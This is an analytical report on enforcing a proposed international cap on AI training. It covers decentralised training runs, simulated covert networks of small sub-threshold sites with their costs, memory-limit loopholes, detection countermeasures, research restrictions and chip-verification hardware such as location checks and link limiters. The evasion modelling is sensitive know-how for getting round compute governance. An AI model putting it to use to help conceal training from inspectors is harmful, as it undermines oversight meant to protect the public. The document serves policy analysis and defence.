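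Covenant-72B was a much larger run on fewer, more powerful sites. Each participant had to provide at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, the generation after the H100. At least 70 participants joined during the run, and on average 17 contributed to each round. The sites trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were training 94.5% of the time.

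Covenant-72B performed roughly as well as a data-centre model from 2023. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which is about the same size and was trained on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 70B on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models were trained on different data. Covenant's developers could draw on better-filtered text than Meta had in 2023, which may have made up for some of the performance lost through decentralised training.

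Rahman estimates that the run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the draft's cap, and in May 2026 described it as the largest published run based on DiLoCo.

Covenant's sites would also have been too large to stay off the register. Rahman's figures for Nvidia's server racks imply that a chip of this generation performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. For eight of them:

8 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (0.99 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 18 H100-equivalents

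The limit is 16, so each site would have been a covered cluster by itself, and would also have exceeded the memory limit MIRI has since proposed. The Covenant-72B run therefore would not have stayed under the draft's limits. But its sites were only slightly too large, and the method doesn't require sites that large.

### Simulating a covert network

Rahman, who works at MIRI, used published experiments to build a simulation of what a network of unregistered sites could train. The simulated evader is a well-funded developer whose sites each have at most 16 H100-equivalents and communicate at 100 megabits per second, about what a household might have. The simulation covers pre-training because that stage needs the most communication. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to spread across sites.

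The calculation has two steps:

equivalent compute = operations performed × efficiency × model-size factor

The efficiency is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for all the losses from spreading training across a network. Processing many batches between exchanges wastes 2 to 10% of the compute, and compressing the updates wastes about 1%. Averaging many copies of the model usually wastes the most, 85% in the worst case. The model-size factor further reduces the estimate when the model is too small for the amount of compute. The final figure is the compute that a well-run data centre would need to train an equally good model.

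Rahman gives the evader about two years. Developers don't normally train for anything like as long, because someone who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money will overtake them. Rahman uses an earlier formula from Epoch AI, in which the longest worthwhile run is one divided by the sum of the growth rates of these three things. At today's rates this is about four and a half months. Under a strict treaty, Rahman assumes that chips would improve by 6% a year, algorithms by 50%, and spending by 3%. Converted to continuous rates, these give:

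1 ÷ (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.03 years

The table shows the cheapest network Rahman found for each level of compute. The costs cover only hardware, not buildings, electricity or staff.

| Compute after efficiency losses (FLOP) | Comparable to | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Just over the draft's cap | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
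| 1.0 × 10²⁵ | EU AI Act threshold | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.0 × 10²⁶ | California SB 53 threshold | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

(The European and Californian laws impose safety and reporting duties on developers whose models pass these thresholds. Neither bans training.)

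The $1.6 million figure has little to do with decentralised training, because a single cluster of 16 H100s running at half its top speed reaches 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Rahman's results match chips running at about 40% of their top speed, and at that speed the evader needs a second site to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. The MIRI draft sets its hardware limit and training cap so close together that almost any cooperation between unregistered sites will break the cap, given enough time.

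Decentralised training makes more of a difference at 10²⁵ FLOP, though even here the evader has an alternative. At 40% of top speed, the number of H100s that could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 740 days (6.4 × 10⁷ seconds) at a single site is:

10²⁵ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 6.4 × 10⁷) ≈ 200

A site with 200 H100s draws about 0.2 megawatts, and inspectors would have difficulty finding it. Together, the 34 small sites need more than twice as many chips, but no single site has to be registered. The evader therefore has no chips to keep off the register, and an inspector who finds one site hasn't yet found a violation. However, inspectors have 34 sites to find instead of one, and each needs people to install and maintain the equipment.

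### Why the largest networks do so badly

The return on spending falls steeply after this. Going from 101 sites to 4,706 multiplies the cost by 42 but the equivalent compute by only 2.7. For $3.8 billion, the evader would get a model that a data centre could match with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 4% of what the largest existing runs have used.

Much of the loss comes from each site's small memory. Extra compute is best spent on increasing the model's size and its training text in roughly equal proportion. A network of small sites can't train a much larger model, so nearly all the extra compute has to go into more text. In the 10²⁶ FLOP case, the model trains on about 50 times as much text as would be ideal for its size, so each additional token improves it very little. This multiplies the equivalent compute by 0.21, reducing it from 10²⁶ to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

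In this case the evader also splits each copy of the model between two sites, which must exchange data over slow connections. At 16 chips per site, the network would have about 75,000 H100s. These chips could perform 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in two years if they ran in one data centre at 40% of their top speed. In Rahman's network they perform only 10²⁶ FLOP, mostly because they are idle while they wait for data. Anyone who could obtain 75,000 chips would do far better to look for a place to hide them together.

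Rahman thinks the model-size factor penalises moderately overtrained models too heavily. Developers often train a small model on more text than is ideal because small models are cheaper to run. Other assumptions favour the evader. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web, and repeating text is less useful than adding new text. The evader is also assumed to avoid detection for two years. A six-month run would leave less time to get caught, but it would need at least four times as many sites for the same compute.

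The results also extrapolate well beyond the experiments behind them. Rahman based the main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provided a partial check at a larger scale and did better than Rahman had assumed. It compressed updates 146-fold with a negligible loss of quality, so Rahman raised the simulation's compression from 16-fold to 150-fold. However, more pessimistic assumptions would roughly halve the equivalent compute at 2,000 sites for networks that split the model among eight sites.

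The figures for up to a few dozen sites seem fairly reliable. Covenant-72B had about 17 sites at a time, so 34 is only twice as many, and the simulation is if anything slightly pessimistic at this scale. Epoch AI's rule of a 1.5-fold loss for every eightfold increase in the number of sites implies that 34 sites need twice as much compute as one data centre, while Rahman's efficiency figure implies 2.7 times as much. The figures for thousands of sites are closer to informed guesses. Rahman is confident that decentralised runs could cross the thresholds in existing and proposed rules, but describes the exact values above 10²⁶ FLOP as substantially uncertain.

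### How far volunteer networks could grow

Unlike the evader in Rahman's scenario, who buys all the hardware, a volunteer network has to attract it. Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that the difficulty of attracting hardware will limit such networks more than any technical problem.

Epoch AI started from INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights that Prime Intellect trained over the internet with 6 × 10²² FLOP. To limit communication, its developers used only infrequent data exchanges and light compression. Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression could allow a run 64 times as large over the same connections, and that exchanging data while training continues could quadruple that, to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Many of the methods haven't been tested together, and Epoch AI doesn't expect all of them to work, but it thinks there are enough to make training at the frontier's scale feasible.

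Gathering the chips would be harder. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold. The decentralised runs were still a thousand times smaller, and would need about five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued. There is some reason to doubt the faster trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, released about 15 months earlier. That is a little over fivefold a year, roughly the same as the frontier, and at that rate the gap would hardly close. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, though, and a single well-funded project could raise the growth rate.

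Epoch AI also looked at how large volunteer computing has become in other fields. Folding@home, in which people lend their computers to simulate how proteins move, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak, more than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined at the time. If a network of that size could train a model for 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds), it would perform:

(2.43 × 10¹⁸) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

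This is about the scale of GPT-4. A more ambitious comparison is with the machines that run Bitcoin, which Epoch AI valued at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But the owners of those machines make money from them, and an AI network would have to pay its contributors about as well to attract as much hardware. Covenant's organisers did reward participants through a blockchain, but on a far smaller scale.

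From these examples, Epoch AI estimated that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but thought it unlikely that they would gather as much compute as the frontier this decade. This is reassuring for a treaty with a cap near the frontier, but much less so for the MIRI draft, because a network the size of Folding@home could exceed the draft's cap 20-fold in 100 days. A halt would also stop the frontier from advancing, so a network that kept growing would catch up sooner.

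Volunteer networks are poorly suited to evasion because they can't recruit strangers and stay secret at the same time. An inspector could have joined either the Pluralis run or the Covenant run. Pluralis published its run's progress on a public dashboard, and computers from 612 different internet addresses applied to join. Covenant's organisers coordinated their run through a public blockchain and let anyone with suitable hardware take part.

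Some of these networks also depend on a central operator, even though they appear leaderless. Pluralis operated the server that admitted contributors and ran the first and last stages of the model entirely on its own machines, so the run could not have continued without the company. Someone could design a network without a central operator, but its members would still need a way to find each other, and many would probably leave once taking part became a crime.

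### Linking a few hidden data centres

A state or a large company has none of these recruitment problems. It can buy its own chips and choose its own staff, and it doesn't need to protect the run against saboteurs among the contributors. If it is prepared to hide chips from the register, it also doesn't need to keep every site below 16 H100-equivalents. It could instead build and link a few medium-sized data centres, each small enough to escape notice.

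Suppose that a state hid eight sites with 1,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 1 megawatt, a size at which MIRI's staff consider detection uncertain. With the usual assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 40% of top speed, and the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI reports for eight sites, a 100-day run would be equivalent to:

8,000 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10⁶) ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than Rahman's 4,706 small sites would achieve in two years. The chips would cost around $250 million at 2025 prices. The alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme involved ten times as many. With 1,000 chips at each site, memory would no longer limit the size of the model. A full year of training would bring the total to about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

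Linking data centres is also the best-tested form of decentralised training, because AI companies have trouble finding enough land and electricity in one place and so want it for commercial reasons. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that one company now joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart and sells them to customers as a single cluster. It uses dedicated optical fibre, which a government could also lay or lease. At the largest scale, Rahman cites a 2025 study in which Epoch AI judged it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Those sites would together use 10 gigawatts, far too much to hide. Google's experiment is closer to what an evader would need, since it used connections that data centres already have.

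The eight-site plan has drawbacks that Rahman's small sites avoid. The state would have to obtain 8,000 chips without leaving a trail in sales records, and an inspector who found any one site would have proof of a violation, because its 1,000 H100s would be more than 60 times the registration limit. A chip register that accounted for nearly all large purchases would make the plan very risky, but it would do much less against 34 sites whose owners had each bought 16 chips legally.

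## Setting hardware limits and detecting decentralised training

An evader could legally keep more useful hardware than sixteen H100s off the register. The original MIRI draft measures a cluster only by its computing rate, because Scher and colleagues thought that a chip's memory mattered less. But memory matters a great deal in decentralised training, because it determines how large a model each site can hold.

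### Why the limit now covers memory

Older chips often have a lot of memory for their speed. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, performs about a third as many operations per second but can have just as much memory, 80 gigabytes. Fifty A100s come to 15.8 H100-equivalents, just under the limit, and have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for sixteen H100s. At Rahman's prices, the fifty A100s also cost less, at $350,000 compared with $400,000.

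The A100 doesn't support the 8-bit format that doubles an H100's speed, so an evader who uses A100s to get more memory trains more slowly. For a large network, the extra memory is worth the lost speed. A site with 16 H100s can train a model of about 91 billion weights, while the largest model that fits at any site under the original limit has about 240 billion. In Rahman's cheapest network for reaching the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, each of the 625 sites has 50 A100s.

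In April 2026 MIRI amended the definition of a covered cluster to include any set of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing rate or memory (1,280 gigabytes). To stay off the register, an evader then has to train a smaller model or split the model between sites, and both waste compute.

Rahman's paper, published in May, estimates that the evader would need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and that a 10²⁵ FLOP model would cost roughly 50% more. The simulated network of 34 sites would then need about 170 sites and cost $46 million instead of $31 million. The number of sites grows faster than the cost because each site holds less hardware, for example 16 A100s instead of 50. In its announcement a month earlier, MIRI had said that the cost nearly doubles. It gave no figure for the size of the run but mentioned tens of thousands of sites, so it probably meant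 a much larger run.

Both estimates may be too high for an evader with a fast connection. Rahman also calculates costs at 1 gigabit per second, ten times the speed in the main results. At that speed, the cheapest way to perform 10²⁵ FLOP uses 16 sites with 16 H100s each and costs $12.9 million. Each site has exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the amendment wouldn't cover it. The model would be only slightly worse than the one from the 34-site network, and a gigabit connection costs very little compared with $400,000 of chips. The memory limit is therefore a weak barrier at 10²⁵ FLOP. It should do more against larger networks, where small models waste more of the compute.

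Rahman expects the amendment to affect few legitimate users. Research workstations with four to eight chips are well below the limit, as is a standard eight-chip H100 server with 640 gigabytes. Studios that render films use a different kind of memory. But owners of older chips face a much stricter rule than in the original draft. Someone with 17 A100s, worth about $119,000, would have to register them, although their combined computing rate is only a third of what that draft allowed.

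### Detecting a network of small sites

Rahman rates six ways of detecting or hindering a decentralised training run by how well each would work and how much it would burden everyone else. The ratings are one researcher's judgement and are not based on trials.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and individuals | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
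| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Memory limit of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends all of these except the first two. Bandwidth caps would make evasion harder and more expensive. In the simulation, performing 10²⁵ FLOP takes 34 sites and $31 million at 100 megabits per second, 168 sites and $119 million at 30, and 3,082 sites and $2.8 billion at 10. But the average upload speed is already 57 megabits per second in the United States and 47 in China, so governments would have to make nearly everyone's internet much slower. A state that wanted to cheat could also exempt its own project.

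Traffic monitoring may not reveal decentralised training, even though the sites in a network have to keep exchanging data. Encryption hides the content of most internet traffic, so a provider can see only how much data a customer sends and where it goes. A site in a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs less than 40 megabits per second, which an ordinary household connection can carry.

Even a very accurate test would produce too many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one customer in 10,000 in a country with 100 million connections, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 innocent customers to find 34 sites. Barnett (2026) still lists help from internet providers as an option in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, but accepts that a competent evader might defeat it. Traffic records would probably be more useful after inspectors had found one site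 and wanted to know which others it had communicated with.

A chip registry works well against decentralised training because the method needs more chips than training in a single data centre, and a registry that covers most of the world's chips leaves fewer unregistered ones to use. It would work better if chips had built-in location verification. Rahman also mentions a proposal to build chips that communicate at high speed only with an approved group of neighbours, and thinks this would directly block decentralised training. That seems doubtful unless the restriction also covers slow connections, because decentralised methods are designed to avoid high-speed communication. No current chip has either feature, and an evader can mix old chips with new ones in the same run.

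Whistleblowers and inspections become more effective as a network grows, because every extra site needs people to install and maintain it and gives inspectors another chance to find evidence. The best argument for the memory limit is that it forces the evader to run more sites. Inspectors would still need to visit several sites at once, since a run that uses Google's newest method can continue after losing some of them. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, fewer than the 34 sites in Rahman's example.

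No countermeasure in the table rates "high" against a state. Rahman thinks a combination of them would make decentralised training detectable again, even when a state is doing the training, but the measures could easily fail together. A government that can keep its chip purchases out of the registry can probably also intimidate its staff and delay inspectors.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, said that fears about decentralised training were overstated, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Only about a dozen companies own enough chips to train a frontier model, wherever the chips are, and linking many data centres would require large, visible fibre-optic construction. Cloud companies also record how customers use their chips, and could share these records to stop anyone from splitting a run among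 several providers.

Heim and Pilz's argument was about frontier models, and it still looks strong for a treaty with a cap near the frontier. It doesn't apply to the MIRI draft, where a few hundred chips and ordinary internet connections are enough for a serious violation. Their suggestion about cloud companies would help under either kind of treaty, since an evader can rent chips as well as buy them.

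### Stopping open networks

Hardware limits do little against a network of volunteers, because most of them own far less than 16 H100-equivalents. Such a network is easy to find because it has to advertise for members. To stop it, governments would have to target what its members share: the software, the organisers and, in many cases, the payments.

The draft treaty restricts research on decentralised methods that could produce superhuman AI outside monitored facilities, and forbids states to assist banned research by funding, publishing, hosting or teaching it. If the inspecting body banned these methods, websites that host code would have to remove the software. Each state would be responsible for any part of the work done on its territory, even if a company in one country hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

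The software is the hardest of these to control, because anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on. The United States controlled encryption as a military technology until 1996, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for restricting research. It is a discouraging precedent for restricting software, because encryption now protects most internet traffic and is one reason monitoring that traffic for illegal training would fail.

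Governments would have more success targeting organisers and payments. A court could order a company like Pluralis to switch off the server that admits contributors. It could not switch off the blockchain that Covenant's organisers used, but prosecutors could charge the organisers, and regulators could ban exchanges from trading the tokens that contributors earn. Without payments, a network would have to rely on volunteers willing to break the law, and it would probably stay small. The main gap would be countries outside the treaty, where organisers could work openly.

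### How limits age

Any fixed limit gradually becomes less effective as training gets more efficient. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years the hardware limit has to be this low to give the same protection:

limit = 16 ÷ *r*ᵗ

If training algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the hardware limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to about one-fifth of one (16 ÷ 81) after four years to stay equally strict. The cap on training would have to fall at the same rate, from 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.2 × 10²², about where the draft now starts to require approval. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, the hardware limit would still be about three H100-equivalents after four years. Rahman assumed this slower rate for a world with research restrictions, after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, but nobody has any data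 on such a world.

Estimates of the present rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of twofold to sixfold. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pre-training. Its lead author, Anson Ho, has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, his best guess was about tenfold a year with post-training included, and he gave an 80% chance that the true rate was between twofold and fiftyfold.

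MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found annual rates of 16-fold to 60-fold among models from 2023 to 2025, and projected about 20-fold for the following year. In October 2026, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* noted that the estimates still differed by an order of magnitude.

| Fall in compute needed per year | Source of the figure | Equivalent of 16 H100s after four years | Time until the limit would have to be one H100 |
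|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Rahman's assumption under a treaty | 3.2 | 6.8 years |
| 3-fold | 2024 study used by Scher and colleagues | 0.2 | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 0.002 | 14 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation for 2026 | 0.0001 | 11 months |

The higher estimates are shaky. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers often have only a few models to compare at each level of ability. One common method, which draws a line through the models that reached a given benchmark score with the least compute, has occasionally produced absurd rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year. Developers also train their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

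MIRI's figures are high partly because they measure how quickly others catch up with something that a leading model can already do. Catching up often takes much less compute than doing it first, because a developer can train a new model on the output of a better one. DistilBERT, an early small language model trained this way, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. The catch-up rate is probably more relevant to a treaty. A halt would stop better models from appearing, but an evader could still learn from the dozens of powerful models that people have already downloaded.

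These estimates are separate from the fall in the price of using AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported that the cost of using AI at a given level of performance had been falling by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. That cost also falls when chips become cheaper or companies cut their profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these causes and found that prices for a given benchmark score were falling fivefold to tenfold a year, but only about threefold after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. A training limit based on the 13-fold figure would therefore be tightened far too quickly.

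A cap on compute might itself slow progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In the experiments, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most improvements are like this, developers who can't train larger models will gain much less from new ideas. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the analysis extrapolates from them to 10²³. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

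The treaty would need a quick way to tighten its limits if progress continued. Under the draft, the head of the inspecting body can change the training caps or the hardware limit immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China must both agree to the change. They would have to tighten the limits repeatedly, and each time the rules would cover more people.

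Cheaper chips add to the problem. Few individuals can now afford 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000, but Rahman reports that the computing power a dollar buys has been growing by 37% a year. At that rate, the same capacity would cost about $140,000 in four years.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because they worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency as well as steady progress. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, which is equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Another jump of that size would let an evader do with about two H100s what now takes 16, and inspectors might have no warning.

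The draft therefore restricts research on decentralised training, better training methods for general-purpose AI, and better AI chips. The inspecting body would divide this research into controlled work, which governments would monitor, and banned work, which they would have to prevent. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal.

The draft's list of approved techniques supports the ban, because an unlisted method in a run's code is evidence that someone has done forbidden research. This works only for runs that developers declare, since people training on a secret network could use any method.

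To check that nobody is doing banned research, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people matter to such research. The leading AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, of whom some hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could escape notice, particularly if they were working on an alternative to present methods.

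The research ban would considerably harm science. Better training methods for general-purpose models often help with narrow applications too, so researchers in permitted fields would lose tools they could have used. Universities would have to stop teaching the banned topics, and anyone who made a forbidden discovery by accident would have to report it and keep it secret.

In the United States, the ban might also be unconstitutional. The closest precedent is a 1946 law under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to use the law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated freedom of speech.

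Some precedents are milder. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA. After the Cold War, an international centre kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they wouldn't sell their skills. Scher and colleagues would combine incentives like these with penalties, which they say may need to be severe.

They acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing, but reply that the present course is worse because it could give control of superhuman AI to between one and ten people. They suggest limiting the new powers by law and putting them under the control of several countries. Readers will find this reply persuasive only if they already expect superhuman AI fairly soon. Anyone who doubts this would see a definite loss of liberty in exchange for protection from a danger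 that may not arise.

Barnett thinks that a halt lasting more than a few months would need some of the restrictions, but lists several ways they could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and states could hide classified programmes. Above all, AI systems could do the research themselves, which would make monitoring human researchers much less effective.

That last possibility is already a practical concern. The draft lets people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to speed up AI research very much. In October 2026, Tadepalli cited AI companies' reports that AI was speeding up their own research. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research kept accelerating with no extra chips or human researchers. The result depended most on the rate of efficiency gains. If existing models can find better training methods, inspectors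 would have to check what people use them for, which is much harder than checking for large training runs.

### Whether compute limits can last

Some critics think compute is the wrong thing to regulate. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in 2024 about American regulation, argues that compute thresholds face two problems. Chips get cheaper, so more small companies cross the threshold and regulators have to raise it to spare them. Training also gets more efficient, so models below the threshold become as capable as the ones it was meant to catch. Eighteen months after GPT-4 came out, models with 8 billion weights matched it on important benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly found that the best open models that can run on one consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

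Hyperdimensional also warns that strict control would drive AI development underground, much as the war on drugs did with the drug trade. It argues that governments should instead accept that they can't control AI and prepare institutions to cope with it. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are too cheap and too hard to defend against. Even defences that would eventually work might arrive too late.

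MIRI cares less about sparing small companies and is willing to restrict them. The two sides largely agree about efficiency, though. Barnett calls algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, and thinks limits on compute would stop working if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett concludes that governments should act soon, and Hyperdimensional that they should plan for a world without such limits. The case for a treaty is therefore much stronger if a few years' delay would be valuable in itself.

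Reasoning models do better when they spend more computation on each answer, and a cap on training doesn't cover that computation. Barnett notes that reaching dangerous abilities this way might take a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring. The inspectors would then need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

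## Verifying chip use when a state may disable the equipment

Even after locating a data centre, inspectors can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Equipment that could detect the difference has to sit inside the building, where the owner has many chances to interfere with it. An owner that is a state, or is protected by one, can also turn inspectors away.

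### What each kind of equipment can prove

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key held in its circuits and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance ≈ 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

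If the chip's reply reaches a server in Singapore after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the reply arrive early. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing, and it fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it to answer from another machine.

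A chip with a time-limited operating licence would use a built-in clock or counter to stop working when the licence ran out. The inspecting body would renew the licence by sending a signed message that nobody else could produce. If a chip was still running, that would prove its licence was valid, but not what the chip had been doing.

A low enough limit on the speed of connections between groups of chips makes large training runs impractically slow. It leaves inference almost unaffected, because groups that only run a finished model can work independently.

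A network tap copies the traffic on a link. At a site that runs a chatbot, it could log the questions and answers. Inspectors would then run some of the same questions through the declared model on a separate cluster and compare the answers. A tap can help establish which model a site is running, which a link limit can't do, but it also copies data that the owner will want to keep secret.

Seals and cameras protect the other equipment but give no information about the computing. A tamper-evident seal shows damage if someone opens a cabinet or disconnects a cable, and a camera may show who did it.

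The table shows how far each idea had got by December 2026. The entries on older chips largely follow Baker and colleagues.

| Equipment | State of development | Can owners add it to chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | In use on some Nvidia chips | Yes, as software, but the most secure versions need newer chips |
| Time-limited licences | Proposal | Not securely, because the chip needs suitable circuits |
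| Limits on links | Prototypes | Yes |
| Network taps | Prototypes | Yes, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Meters exist, but researchers haven't solved how to interpret the readings | Yes |
| Seals and cameras | Long used in nuclear inspections, but tamper-proof server enclosures still need design work | Yes |

Location checks are the furthest along, because American export controls have created demand for them. In December 2025 Nvidia described monitoring software that its customers could choose to install. According to Wccftech, the software could show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool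 To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

The GPU location tool covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). If all of these chips were B200s, they would make up about 1% of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia hasn't said when its tracking requirement will start or whether it covers equipment that customers already own, according to ifeng's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026).

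Nvidia says the service can also use cryptography to confirm a chip's integrity. According to Converge Digest, this works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200. It therefore doesn't work on the H200s that China may buy under licence.

Chips that both sides could trust would take much longer. Baker and colleagues list several steps that nobody has completed. Engineers would need to produce open designs for the security features so experts from every country could examine them. Inspectors would need a way to scan finished chips and confirm they match the design, because China would have little reason to trust a chip on an American company's word. Chipmakers would then have to build the features into their leading products.

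The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require location checks or similar measures on exported chips, gives one indication of how long such measures might take to introduce. It allows a year for basic measures and, as *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reads it, about four years for more advanced ones. These are legal deadlines in a bill aimed at smuggling, not engineering estimates for a treaty. Once new chips had the measures, owners would still have years of older chips to replace.

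### Testing limits on links

Link limits need no new chips, so they are one of the few options a treaty could use early. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI, tested them in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*.

They rented two machines, each with two of Nvidia's A100 chips, and joined them with a 100-gigabit link. They installed software on both machines that measured the traffic between them, then ran three kinds of work:

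1. Ordinary training, in which they fine-tuned two small language models across both machines.
2. Inference, in which finished models summarised text, drew pictures or made short videos.
3. Training with DiLoCo, in which the machines processed 500 batches between exchanges.

Ordinary training averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second. Text inference produced around 10 kilobytes per second, at least 200,000 times less. Image generation came closest to training, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore set the software to raise an alarm at 1 megabyte per second.

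DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The link was idle for most of the run, but each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the software flagged. A second alarm went off if more than 2 gigabytes crossed the link in an hour, to catch bursts that fell between the software's measurements, which were 15 seconds apart.

Loading a model also set off the alarm. At 16 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model in the text test is 140 gigabytes and would take 39 hours to send over a link limited to 1 megabyte per second. Inspectors could allow occasional bursts, or route models through a server they trust on the way to the chips.

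The results are encouraging for a method that takes so little work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a company could install simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, without changing its main code. The measurements also reveal little about the company's business, because they record the amount of traffic, not its content.

But the software ran on the monitored party's own machines, so an owner could make it report false numbers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version trivially spoofable. A serious version would need a limiter in separate, sealed hardware that both sides had examined. Amodo, one of the groups that have built prototype taps, has taken a step in that direction by building a limiter on a network card with its own processor.

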